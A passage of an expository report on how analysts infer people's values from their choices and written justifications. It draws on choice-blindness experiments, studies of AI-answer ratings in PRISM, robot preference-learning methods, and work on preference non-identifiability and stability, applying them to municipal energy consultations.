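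In the average rankings, method M puts leadership first, while method C puts it at the bottom with self-determination. The combined method also puts leadership among the bottom three, yet that method matched the judges about as often as method M did. A municipality therefore couldn't use this evaluation to find out whether residents most want someone to take charge.

### Scheffler's argument and what it supports

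The case for trusting justifications comes from Samuel Scheffler's view that what people value shows in how they deliberate. Tenen (2022), in *How Final and Non-Final Valuing Differ*, sets out the four parts of Scheffler's account of valuing something for its own sake. A person who values something

- believes that it is good or worthy
- is prone to feel various emotions about it, depending on the context
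- tends to feel that those emotions are appropriate
- is disposed to treat certain considerations about it as reasons for action when deliberating.

Scheffler argues in *Projects, Relationships, and Reasons* that valuing a relationship partly means being disposed to treat the other person's needs as reasons to act. If Amber values her relationship with her mother, for example, she will treat her mother's need for company as a reason when she considers the rules for nursing homes.

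Method MC requires the further assumptions that people write down the reasons they deliberated with and that a value they didn't mention for an option played no part in choosing it. Scheffler's account doesn't establish either assumption, since someone can be disposed to treat something as a reason without being disposed to type it into a survey.

Siebert and colleagues give the example of Alice, who values online privacy but shares a photo from her conference presentation because recognition matters more to her in that case. If she never considered privacy relevant to any decision, she probably wouldn't value it. The example supports that conclusion, but MC draws a much stronger one from a single comment.

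Scheffler's account also covers only what people value for its own sake. Tenen argues that people value other things for what they contribute, often without thinking about them. Most people don't think about the wiring in their refrigerator, but they would want to repair it if it failed. Residents may value cost-effectiveness in the same way. Someone who wants the municipality to have money left for schools might not mention cost until a proposal looks wasteful.

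When a person cites a value, this is therefore fairly good evidence that she holds it, relative to how weakly an omission suggests that she doesn't. All four methods treat cited and uncited values differently, but MC goes furthest because it uses the omission of a value as a reason to delete a link.

### Evidence that people misreport their reasons

A value that someone cites to justify a choice may not have influenced it. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people explain their behaviour using general theories about what usually causes it, because they can't observe the mental process behind it. In one experiment, people compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. When they explained their choice, nobody mentioned position, and they described differences that didn't exist.

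Other studies in their review suggest that people can also be wrong about their past views. In one, participants wrote an essay against their own position and changed their minds as a result. When the experimenters asked them what they had thought a week earlier, the participants said their opinion had always been the same.

Nisbett and Wilson expected people to report their reasons correctly when the real influence is noticeable and a plausible cause of the behaviour. In an energy consultation, cost and landscape meet both conditions, but the order of the options on the screen meets neither. The interpretation of the stockings experiment is also still disputed. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that people who cite it as proof that introspection is untrustworthy are mistaken about what introspection is supposed to reveal.

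Experiments on choice blindness show people justifying choices they never made. Johansson and colleagues asked participants which of two faces was more attractive, then usually handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked for their reasons. In three of the 15 trials, the researchers used a card trick to hand them the other photograph instead. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, participants missed 87% of the swaps at the time, and 70% of the swaps remained undetected after the experiment. Some of the reasons participants gave referred to features that only the face they had not chosen had.

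Justifications for choices a person didn't actually make are hard to recognise from their wording. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* notes that earlier comparisons found no significant difference in certainty, specificity, emotion or complexity between reasons for swapped choices and reasons for genuine ones. An analyst therefore can't treat a justification as more trustworthy just because it is confident and detailed.

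In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) repeated the experiment with AI-written answers. Fifty people chose the better of two answers, and in four trials each, the next page presented the rejected answer as their choice. They failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps. One participant chose an answer explaining how Lucifer came to be called the morning star, then saw the swapped answer, which claimed that Lucifer is a planet, and praised it as specific and accurate.

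The effect varies by topic and may partly reflect people not reporting swaps they noticed. Wu reports that when experimenters reversed people's answers to moral and political questions, people noticed between a third and half of the swaps. In Wu's own study, some people who hadn't reported a swap still wrote justifications that matched their original choice. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* presents evidence from pupil measurements that people can detect a swap without saying so.

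According to Wu, swapped choices also influenced what people chose later, so the preferences themselves weren't fixed. These experiments therefore don't give an analyst a simple reason to trust choices over justifications. If an analyst checks a model by showing Amber a ranking and asking why care comes second, she may give a convincing explanation for a ranking that is wrong. It is safer to ask for her reasons before showing her what the model inferred, and to let her check that the recorded choices are hers.

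### Evidence that people know what mattered to them

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, found much more self-knowledge. Participants made 100 choices between two rental homes or two films, each with nine attributes, such as a home's size or the quality of a film's plot. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with weights fitted to the choices.

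The correlation between each person's reported and fitted weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. About half of the participants in the home studies relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report. Without such participants, the averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52.

Nisbett and Wilson would say that when people report their priorities accurately, they are applying general theories that happen to be right. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed each participant's choices to an observer, who earned a bonus for inferring the weights correctly. The observers' average correlations were lower than the participants' own by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. People therefore seem to know something about their own choices that outsiders can't infer from watching. This is another reason to ask residents about their priorities rather than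 rely on outside judges.

The accuracy of individual participants' self-reports ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. None of the personal characteristics the researchers measured predicted it, including how insightful participants thought they were. Participants were better at reporting their weights than their method of deciding. For each of three shortcuts, such as considering only one attribute, between 35% and 47% correctly reported whether they had used it. Only 40% had weighed and added up all the attributes, as the standard formula for fitted weights assumes everyone does.

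The conditions also favoured accurate reports, because the experimenters had told participants to pay attention to how they chose and the nine attributes were in front of them throughout. In the stockings experiment, by contrast, nobody had a list that included position. Residents of Súdwest-Fryslân had no list of values and allocated points only once, so their justifications are probably less complete than the reports from the nine-attribute experiment.

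### What people reward in AI answers

In a larger study, *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) compared several kinds of self-report with the same people's judgements by reanalysing PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. Participants first rated how important various attributes of AI answers were to them. They then held a median of six conversations, each beginning with up to four AI models answering the same message, and rated every answer from 1 to 100. After each conversation, they rated how well the best answer did on each attribute and how important each attribute had been in choosing it. The analysis covers 29,347 answers rated by 1,396 people and seven attributes, including factuality, helpfulness and safety.

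The survey omitted some of the features most closely associated with the ratings. An answer one standard deviation longer received 5.6 more points on average. Lists and headings added 1.9 points, while language that refused the request or included a disclaimer about being an AI subtracted 2.1. Relevance to the message had the strongest association of the text measures designed to match the survey's attributes, at 3.7 points. Phrases expressing caution, used as the measure of safety, made almost no difference.

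The three kinds of self-report revealed different things:

| What people reported | What it predicted | What it didn't predict |
|---|---|---|
| General importance of each attribute | Higher ratings for models that other participants considered strong on that attribute | The weight a person gave to text measures of the attributes, or to length |
| Requests for shorter or longer answers | The weight a person gave to length, including in later conversations | More than a tiny improvement in predicting which answers she would prefer |
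| Importance of each attribute in a particular choice | How well she thought the chosen answer did on that attribute | Much about the measured differences between the texts |

Chen and colleagues first tested whether people who considered an attribute more important also gave more weight to its text measure. The average effect was 0.09 points, indistinguishable from zero. They then replaced each text measure with other participants' opinions of the model that wrote the answer. The average effect rose to 0.93 points, and it disappeared when they paired each priority with the wrong attribute.

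An apparent conflict between stated priorities and choices can come from how the analyst measures an attribute. Someone who values factual answers may reward answers that seem factual to her, even if they don't contain more of the numbers and names the analyst counted to measure factuality. Longer answers also seemed more factual to participants, so a preference for length may be partly a preference for information.

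The value-option matrix can create the same kind of false conflict. One resident who cares about cost may support storage because she expects it to save money, while another who cares about cost may reject it because she expects it to lose money. If the matrix assigns everyone the same view of storage, one of them will seem to contradict herself. The analyst should ask a resident what she expects the option to do before deciding that her choices conflict with her stated reasons.

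Requests for shorter or longer answers predicted the weight people gave to length better than their stated priorities did. People who asked for shorter answers more often in their other conversations gave less weight to length. An increase of one standard deviation in the frequency of these requests reduced the 5.6-point effect by about 0.8 points. People's stated relative priorities among the seven attributes added no detectable information. The analysis probably missed many requests, because the search software found only about a fifth of those a human reader identified.

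After each choice, people rated how important each attribute had been. These ratings had a standardised association of 0.55 with how well they thought the answer did on the same attribute, and of less than 0.05 with length. The ratings describe how an answer seemed to the reader, but we can learn little from them about which features of the text made it seem that way.

People in this study differed consistently in how much their choices rewarded length, but six conversations were too few to estimate one person's weights. When Chen and colleagues estimated the weights separately from two halves of someone's conversations, the results were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.02. The importance ratings people gave after each choice were much more consistent, with correlations from 0.55 to 0.76. But consistent ratings can still be inaccurate, since a person can repeat the same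 mistaken theory about herself each time.

Personal information also did little to improve predictions of which answers people would prefer in conversations left out of the fitting. A model based on everyone's ratings ordered 65.8% of pairs of answers correctly. Adding the most useful personal information raised that by 0.13 percentage points, while using a better model of the whole group raised it by 1.11.

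### When to favour choices, justifications or neither

Choices deserve more weight when a person has made many of them and the options vary independently on known attributes. Each participant in the film and housing studies made 100 choices between options designed by the experimenters, which is very different from a single allocation of points. Choices also better reveal influences that people are unlikely to notice or mention, such as the position of an option or the length of an answer. A model meant to predict behaviour should include these influences but keep them separate from values, because someone who tends to choose the option on the right doesn't necessarily value it for being there.

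Justifications deserve more weight when there are few choices and several values could explain each of them, as in Súdwest-Fryslân. They are most credible when the person wrote them at the time of the choice, without seeing the model's interpretation, and has confirmed the labels. Specific statements are particularly useful, because an analyst can infer more about future choices from "No turbines within sight of the village" than from a high rating for landscape. Justifications also matter when a municipality wants to know what residents want it to consider, even if those considerations didn't cause their original choices.

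In either case, the analyst can raise a value when someone cites it without lowering the values they don't mention. Method TB does this for ties. Where MC would delete a link because the person didn't mention the value, the analyst can mark the link as uncertain and compute the ranking both with and without it. A ranking for someone who has written nothing should carry a warning that it partly reflects other people's justifications.

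The analyst should leave the conflict unresolved if it remains after the person has confirmed the labels and explained what she expects each option to do. Liscio and colleagues suggest inviting her to reflect on it, after which she may change her choices or add to her justifications. She may also decide that both are right, because she believes in a value that she doesn't always act on.

When choices and justifications conflict, the model can leave the conflict open by listing only the comparisons that both support. Recording a tie would mean that the two values matter equally. The invented participant's points and justifications agree on only two of the ten pairs. Landscape and leadership each matter more to her than self-determination. The order of landscape and leadership is unknown, as is where cost-effectiveness and cooperation rank.

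## Asking new questions to settle a disputed priority

A resident may accept every value and label in her model but dispute the order of two values. If her existing choices don't determine the two weights, as Amber's didn't for care and mental health, the analyst has to ask her new questions.

### Why more of the same choices won't help

Suppose a resident has compared 50 pairs of energy proposals. In every pair, one proposal saves each household €100 a year and also does less damage to the landscape, by one point on some scale. She picks that proposal 88% of the time. In the logistic choice model, this means that

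w_cost + w_landscape = ln(0.88 / 0.12) ≈ 2

Fifty more pairs of this kind would help estimate the total more precisely but would not show how it divides between the two values. The analyst can instead ask her to choose between no change and a proposal that saves €100 but does one point of damage to the landscape. Her answer depends on w_cost − w_landscape.

| Weights (cost, landscape) | Picks the cheaper option in the old pairs | Picks the cheaper option in the new question |
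|---|---|---|
| 1.8, 0.2 | 88% | 83% |
| 1.0, 1.0 | 88% | 50% |
| 0.2, 1.8 | 88% | 17% |

If the analyst initially considers the first and last rows equally likely, a single answer in favour of the saving raises the probability of the first row to 83%. People sometimes answer carelessly, so a few more questions are worthwhile. If she takes the saving in four out of five, the odds in favour of the first row rise to e^(1.6 × 3), or about 120 to 1. That calculation treats her answers as independent, so the questions should differ enough that she doesn't just repeat herself.

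The analyst can also vary the saving until she is undecided. If that happens at €300, one point of landscape matters as much to her as three savings of €100, so w_landscape = 3 × w_cost. The two weights must add up to 2 to fit the old choices, so they are 0.5 for cost and 1.5 for landscape.

Software can choose such questions by calculating how much the answer to each is expected to reduce uncertainty about the weights. With only the first and last rows as candidates, there is one bit of uncertainty. Another pair of the old kind would remove none of it, because both candidates predict the same answer, while the new question would remove about 0.35 bits on average. Her answer can be hard to predict and still reveal nothing, as it would if both candidates gave her a 50% chance of choosing either option.

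### Finding out what someone neglected to show

In a survey, the analyst writes the options and can check in advance that cost and landscape vary separately. A robot that learns from demonstrations has less control, because the demonstrator decides how to move. She may keep a coffee cup upright but carry it past a laptop at varying distances, either because the distance doesn't matter to her or because she is concentrating on the cup.

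Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, represent this ambiguity by giving each feature i both a weight θ_i and an attention level β_i:

P(movement) ∝ e^(Σ β_i × θ_i × φ_i)

Here φ_i is the movement's total on feature i. Only the product of β_i and θ_i affects her behaviour, so a product near zero could mean indifference or inattention. Their method looks for features that may have been neglected, then asks about them:

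1. It measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations. Features that people pursue consistently tend to vary little.
2. It compares this variation with that of simulated people who either pursue or ignore the feature, since a large variation for one feature may be normal for another.
3. It finds the set of features that the person most probably neglected. A language model first removes features that seem irrelevant to the task.
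4. The robot names the neglected features in a fixed sentence, such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and requests new demonstrations.
5. It estimates the weights again, relying mainly on the new demonstrations for the features it named and on the old ones for the rest.

A feature can vary little because the layout of the table kept it nearly constant, even if the person paid no attention to it. The method could then wrongly classify it as a feature that the person had taught well.

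In simulations, the robot started with ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of four features, then received up to five more. Targeted requests led to better behaviour than requests about randomly chosen features, whichever single feature was missing. They also helped when two were missing, though how much depended on the pair. An underspecified weight doesn't always need settling. For example, neglecting the cup's height above the table did little harm to begin with, because movements that were good in the other three respects often kept the cup low anyway.

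Merker and colleagues then had 12 people guide a real robot arm after three kinds of request. They scored the quality of the robot's preferred movements on a scale from 0% for the worst available to 100% for the best.

| Request for more demonstrations | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 |
| The robot first shows how it would move | −0.016 |
| The robot names the neglected feature | +0.021 |

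The gain was small, and it depended on the last step of the method. When the researchers gave all demonstrations equal weight, naming the feature changed the score by −0.017, no better than the other requests. When they applied the special weighting to all three kinds of request, the requests no longer differed significantly. But that weighting is only justified if someone has told the participant what to concentrate on. Much of the benefit of naming a feature therefore seems to come from knowing what the new evidence is about. An analyst should record what they asked the resident to consider in each follow-up question.

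People who only watched the robot move often misidentified what it had failed to learn. A resident who sees a wrong ranking may have the same difficulty, so it is better for the question to name the two values in doubt. The study didn't test whether such questions can distinguish neglect from indifference, because participants knew that all four features mattered and the robot always named the right feature.

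### Asking for comparisons instead

Repeating a demonstration means redoing a task the person has already struggled with. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, the same researchers have the robot show the person two movements and ask which is better. Before choosing its questions, the robot keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, discards its estimates for the neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. The most informative questions are then mostly about the neglected features.

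In simulations, this method scored 13.0% higher than standard active learning after five questions and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest gain in any setting was 30.8%, after four questions. The method also learned faster than random questioning. Standard active learning, too, chooses the most informative question it can find, but it starts from everything inferred from the demonstrations, so it uses its first questions to correct mistaken inferences.

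If the method wrongly flags a well-taught feature as neglected, it throws away a good estimate, and the robot does worse until new answers replace it. The accompanying study of 12 people avoided this problem by giving the robot the correct list of neglected features. There, the better starting point and an explanation of what to focus on each improved the result, and they worked best together. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer.

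Directing people's attention has a drawback when the dispute is about priorities. In simulations with one neglected feature, telling people to consider only that feature helped at first, but results worsened with more answers. The answers showed that the feature mattered, but not how much of the other features a person would give up for it. One participant was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the rest. To settle a dispute between cost and landscape, the question should therefore name both and have the resident weigh them against each other.

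### Learning from when and how people object

People also provide comparisons without being asked, by stepping in when something goes wrong. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) studied 876 corrections by 120 people supervising a robot arm as it picked up and placed objects.

They extracted two kinds of comparison from each correction. The first assumes that the person prefers the corrected movement to the one the robot had planned, but not that the correction is ideal. The second assumes that she thought the robot's behaviour was getting steadily worse before she stepped in, so she preferred each moment to the one after it.

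The researchers couldn't observe what a person valued, so they tested whether they could use the learned values to identify where she wanted the object to go and predict when she would next intervene. Both columns show results from the runs used to choose the model's settings, and lower numbers are better.

| Comparison used | Error in identifying the goal | Error in predicting the intervention |
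|---|---|---|
| Corrected against planned movement, each as a whole | 0.70 | 1.12 seconds |
| Corrected against planned movement, moment by moment | 0.07 | 1.18 seconds |
| Each moment before the correction against the next | 0.16 | 0.94 seconds |

The way people corrected the robot was most informative about the goal, and the timing of their corrections was most informative about the next intervention. A model that combined the two did well on both tests, including with people it hadn't seen in training, but it wasn't significantly better than the best single source on either test. The goals were positions on a table, and the model learned from examples in which the right position was known, whereas priorities among values are harder to check.

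Consultations could collect similar evidence by letting residents edit a plan as it develops. If a resident accepts three drafts without changes and then edits the fourth, her edit shows that she prefers her version to the fourth draft. The reason may lie in what changed between the third and fourth drafts. Her acceptance of the earlier drafts is weaker evidence, since she may not have read them carefully.

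### What more choices can't settle

All these methods assume something about how people turn values into choices. The logistic model, for instance, assumes that a person usually picks the option she values more. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that no amount of behaviour can confirm such an assumption. Liscio and colleagues cite the 2018 publication of this result.

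Their argument supposes that an observer already knows what a person would do in every possible situation. The observer wants to explain this behaviour as the product of her values, R, and a decision procedure, p, which includes all her biases and mistakes. Many pairs of p and R produce exactly the same behaviour:

| Decision procedure | Values |
|---|---|
| Usually picks what she values more | Saving money and sparing the landscape |
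| Usually picks what she values less | Wasting money and spoiling the landscape |
| Acts the same way whatever she values | None |
| Always picks what she values most | Doing exactly what she does |
| Always picks what she values least | Not doing what she does |

The last two rows describe a perfect maximiser of R and a perfect minimiser of −R. The first two rows show the same reversal for someone who makes mistakes. In the logistic model, changing the weights from 0.5 and 1.5 to −0.5 and −1.5 reverses the sign of every score. If the person also tends to choose the option with the lower score, every probability stays the same. No choice can distinguish these two explanations, including the one in the new question about cost and landscape.

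Scientists often choose the simplest of several competing explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and find that choosing the simplest pair doesn't help. A program that describes both p and R needs only a few extra instructions to produce the behaviour, so the shortest description of a pair can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour alone. The pairs in the last three rows need little more than that, so they are among the simplest available. Reversing both signs also takes only a few instructions, which makes the second row about as simple as the first.

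A realistic account is probably longer, because it has to specify people's biases in detail. One example in the paper is anchoring, where an irrelevant number affects what people will pay. A full account would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann present this part of the argument as a conjecture, and the reversal of signs doesn't depend on it. Their results also depend on using a reasonable programming language, a notion they can't fully define.

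Inference is still possible despite this result. People routinely judge what others want, and often agree, because they share assumptions that they didn't learn from behaviour alone, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. Assuming that a resident tends to choose what she values more rules out the second row. Limiting her possible values to a short list rules out most versions of the last two rows, because "doing exactly what she does" isn't on the list. Justifications can also help, but only if the analyst assumes that people usually mean what they write.

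### How far a wrong model of choice distorts the values

A realistic danger is a model of choice that is roughly right but ignores, say, short-sightedness. Suppose a resident is undecided about a proposal that would damage the landscape by one point now and save her €1,000 in ten years. Under a model that ignores the delay, a point of landscape is worth €1,000 to her. If she actually discounts future money by 10% a year, the saving is worth only 1,000 / 1.1^10 ≈ €386 to her today, so the model overstates her concern for the landscape by a factor of 2.6.

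Researchers disagree about how bad such errors can get. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) first proves that when actions can vary continuously, the inferred weights can be wildly wrong even if a person behaves almost exactly as the model assumes in every situation. But the proof uses an artificial person who departs from the model at precisely the actions the observer happens to record.

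Their second result rules out such cases by assuming that the probability of a choice changes smoothly with the weights, in a sense called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if making chocolate more rewarding has already led someone to prefer it to vanilla, making it more rewarding still can't switch her back. Then

average squared error in the weights ≤ (2 / c) × average error in the model of choice

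where c measures how strongly the condition holds, and the error in the model is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. Because the left side is squared, making the model of choice 100 times more accurate reduces the limit on the error in the weights by a factor of only 10.

Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations of people who were short-sighted, overestimated their control or were still learning a task. They also recorded ten people playing a spacecraft landing game. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the landing pad, so a model that assumed near-perfect play inferred the wrong target. The error shrank steadily as the researchers made the model more like the players.

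Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are less optimistic. They object to measuring error by the distance between weights, because weights that are far apart can rank all options identically (1 and 3 versus 10 and 30), while weights that are close can rank them in reverse (0.01 and 0.03 versus −0.01 and −0.03). They instead use a distance that is 0 when two sets of values rank all courses of action the same way and 1 when the rankings are opposite.

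By this measure, a wrong assumption about how consistently people choose is harmless in the standard models, because it only rescales the values. But any mistake in the discount rate, however small, leads to an error of about 0.5 for some values. The same is true of a wrong assumption about what people's actions will lead to. In a consultation, this resembles misjudging what a resident expects a proposal to do.

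These are worst cases, and they don't show how often such errors occur. The proofs rely on pairs of value sets that produce the same behaviour at one discount rate but differ greatly at another. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the possible values might exclude these pairs, as long as the true values remain. A short value list could therefore protect the analyst from this kind of error, but only if it includes everything important.

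Experiments suggest that modeling the right type of bias matters more than getting its strength exactly right. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated biased people in randomly generated decision problems and a driving task. Treating a systematic bias as random noise led to very poor inferences. Inferences were often much better when the model included the right type of bias, even at the wrong strength. An analyst who suspects that residents are short-sighted should therefore include a rough discount rate, even if the exact rate is unknown.

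### Assumptions and evidence that help

The simplest remedy is to ask a question that doesn't depend on the doubtful assumption. If the saving offered to the resident above is immediate, her discount rate no longer matters. If she is undecided at €386, a point of landscape is worth that much to her, and comparing this answer with the earlier one reveals her discount rate. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes work showing that evidence from several environments can narrow down the possible values. This still relies on a model of how people choose, so varied questions work best when they also test the model's assumptions.

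Sometimes an analyst only needs to know which option a person would consider best. For this purpose, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) counts a model as robust if the inferred values lead to the same best courses of action as the true ones. According to the summary in *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025), the usual assumption of noisy but rational choice is robust in this sense only if people take the best action more often than any other. This condition is much weaker than assuming the exact logistic formula, but it fails for someone whose bias usually leads her to the wrong option.

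Another kind of evidence comes from people whose goals are already known. Schwarzer and colleagues train a model on examples of behaviour paired with the goals behind it, so it learns to infer goals without a theory of how people make decisions. It can learn even from gestures or very poor attempts at a task. They prove that, with enough data, its inferences become as good as the behaviour allows, provided that people behave the same way in training and later use.

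Bobu and colleagues did something similar when they calibrated their robot by telling people which feature to correct. A policy team could give volunteers an invented resident's priorities and ask them to choose on her behalf. If volunteers who know that she cares about long-term savings still pick the option with the lowest initial price, the team has evidence of a bias that its model should include. But people may take more or less care with their own money, so the team would be assuming that the bias carries over.

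If no new evidence is available, the analyst can re-estimate the priorities under several plausible models of choice. Suppose landscape ranks above cost at every discount rate from 0 to 10%. The dispute then doesn't depend on how short-sighted the resident is, and the analyst can look for its cause elsewhere. If the order changes at 4%, the next question should be about how the resident weighs the present against the future rather than about landscape.

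## Telling an error from noise or a change of mind

A model that predicted a person's choices well in March may predict them badly in June. The model may have been wrong from the start in a way the earlier choices didn't reveal. The person may also have answered carelessly, the context may have changed, or she may have changed her mind.

The quickest check is to ask some of the old questions again. For example, the model that omits care from Amber's values predicts her well until someone proposes reopening gyms, and then she seems to have lost interest in mental health. If she gives the same answers as before, she probably hasn't changed her mind, and the model was wrong all along. If her answers differ, the analyst needs to know how often she contradicts herself when nothing has changed.

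### How often people contradict themselves

Keswani and colleagues measured this in their kidney study by inviting people to up to five sessions, about 45 hours apart on average. The results cover only the 404 of 1,410 participants who passed the attention checks in at least three sessions. Each session had 60 comparisons, and the same six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the features and the side on which each patient appeared so that participants wouldn't recognise the pairs.

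Response stability is the share of times a person gave her more frequent answer to a repeated pair. If she saw a pair ten times and chose patient A eight times, her response stability for that pair is 0.8. The minimum is 0.5, but someone who guesses usually scores higher because one answer tends to occur more often by chance. Someone who flipped a coin would average 0.66 over six showings.

Model stability shows whether the person's weights seem to stay the same. The researchers fitted a separate model to each session's choices, used the models from two sessions to predict the same 10,000 random pairs, and corrected the agreement for chance:

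model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models agree on 85% of the pairs and chance would produce 50%, model stability is 0.35 / 0.5 = 0.7.

On average, participants changed their answer to the same pair 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and less consistent when the features were evenly split, either with two favouring each patient and the rest equal or with four favouring each. People who took more features into account changed their answers more often.

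These changes don't show that anyone's priorities shifted. A person with fixed weights who has a 90% chance of choosing patient A will still choose B one time in ten. The logistic model predicts rates of 6% to 20% when the more likely choice has a probability between 80% and 94%.

Model stability fell slightly as the time between sessions grew (rank correlation −0.12). Part of any disagreement between two sessions' models is estimation error, since each model has eight weights fitted to 60 choices. Chen and colleagues had the same problem with ratings of AI answers, where a median of six conversations per person was too few to estimate individual weights well. An analyst can check for estimation error by fitting separate models to two halves of one session and using their disagreement as the baseline.

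### Four patterns of change

Keswani and colleagues divided participants at the median of each measure, which gave four groups.

| Repeated answers | Models across sessions | People | What happened over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Used few features from the start and relied increasingly on the most important one |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Started with more features, then narrowed them down |
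| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many features, with similar weights throughout |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used many features, with weights that shifted between sessions |

A median split labels about half the participants unstable no matter how consistent they are, so the group sizes don't measure how common instability is. The patterns are more useful because they call for different responses.

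People who start to consider fewer features may be getting tired, in which case their earlier, fuller deliberation is the better guide. They may also be working out what matters to them, which would favour their later choices. An analyst could try to tell which by comparing the beginning and end of each session. Tired people should go back to using more features after a break, while people who have settled on a view should not.

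For people whose weights are steady but whose answers vary, averaging their answers makes sense. They are inconsistent mostly on close calls, and more answers will make the estimated weights more precise.

When a person's answers and weights both shift between sessions, neither the average nor the latest session is a reliable guide to their values. Participants who shifted in this way decided faster than those whose answers changed but whose weights stayed steady. They may have thought less, but they may also have judged each case separately. Keswani and colleagues suggest presenting more cases to people whose preferences are still forming, and pointing out inconsistencies to people who deliberate in a complex way. They concede that choices alone can't show which description fits a person, and recommend collecting people's reasons as well.

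Instability also made people harder to predict. Models trained on one person's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the group that was unstable on both measures than for the group stable on both. The gap was 5 points for a language model fine-tuned on everyone's choices, but that model made more errors than the single-person models for all four groups. In three of four tests, predictions for the least stable group got worse as more questions passed since training.

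Some of a model's prediction error is unavoidable. If Amber chooses the same one of two options 90% of the time, two of her answers will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), and no model can predict her with more than 90% accuracy. An analyst should compare a model's accuracy with that limit before looking for a fault in the model.

### The same people two years later

The kidney study lasted about two weeks at most, and its patients were hypothetical. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) returned to 530 participants from PRISM, the dataset of ratings of AI answers, nearly two years after the original study. The share who used AI language models daily had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%.

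In 2023, each participant wrote a short description of how an AI should behave. When the researchers later showed participants their own descriptions, 92.0% agreed or strongly agreed that the text still reflected their preferences. Almost half (46.8%) edited it, but the average edit changed only 121 characters. The wish for personalised guidance was the only theme that became significantly more common, rising from 42.2% to 49.8%.

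This is better evidence that people's general wishes last than that their priorities do. The choice-blindness experiments showed that people often accept a statement presented as their own. A general description can also stay accurate while the balance between two values shifts.

The study also shows how easily an analyst could mistake a difference in method for a change of mind. Participants talked to four AI models, then rated and ranked them. They gave their highest rating and their first rank to the same model only 68.8% of the time, although they made both judgements in the same sitting. An analyst who compared ratings from 2023 with rankings from 2025 would therefore infer many changes of mind that never happened.

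The 2023 ratings were still useful. Participants choosing between four opening answers picked the one from a model fine-tuned on everyone's 2023 ratings 28.5% of the time, and the one from the original model 22.0% of the time. A version that also adapted to the participant's own ratings was picked 31.8% of the time. The small gain from adapting to individuals could mean that their preferences had changed since 2023, but a handful of conversations may also have been too little to learn them from.

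### Carelessness, context and real changes

The content of a question can help explain why an answer changed. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined 44 cases in which a PRISM participant scored an identical exchange more than once and the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. (RLHF is the training of AI models on human feedback.)

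- In 57% of cases, the content gave people no basis for a preference. One person scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100.
- In 32%, people seemed to form a judgement on the spot. One person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced at first and evasive later.
- In 9%, people seemed to have misread the task.
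- The one remaining case (2%) looked like a real but unsettled opinion.

The researchers assigned these causes from the content without asking the participants, so the percentages are rough. They also warn that consistency doesn't guarantee a correct reading. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every repeat test.

Removing inconsistent people can bias a model of a group. In a second dataset, the more consistent raters judged prompts 13 points more harmful on average, and excluding the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026) describes a gentler method that repeats 20 of 1,800 scenarios and weights each participant by their consistency, but it still gives less influence to people who find the choices difficult.

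Another option is to discard weak preferences. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people judge the same pairs of AI answers again after three days. Their "slightly better" judgements were so inconsistent that the researchers tested models only on the "much better" ones. An analyst estimating priorities should be reluctant to discard close choices, because they reveal the most about how much of one value a person would give up for another. The logistic model can include them because it allows for inconsistency in close choices.

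Context can change a person's answer without changing their values. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that hunger, scarcity and the wording of a question affect what people choose. According to *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), immediate judgements tend to rely on obvious cues such as fluency, while later ones can take consequences into account. If Amber ranks safety above freedom during a pandemic and returns to her old ranking afterwards, the model needs to record both rankings and the context of each.

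Lasting changes in preferences often follow events in people's lives. In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks. Participants named an experience they had planned and rated six preferences it might affect, then rated them again two weeks later. After 17.5% of the 470 events analysed, two to five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of these changes may come from careless ratings, but an event that shifts several related preferences at once is a good reason to ask about them.

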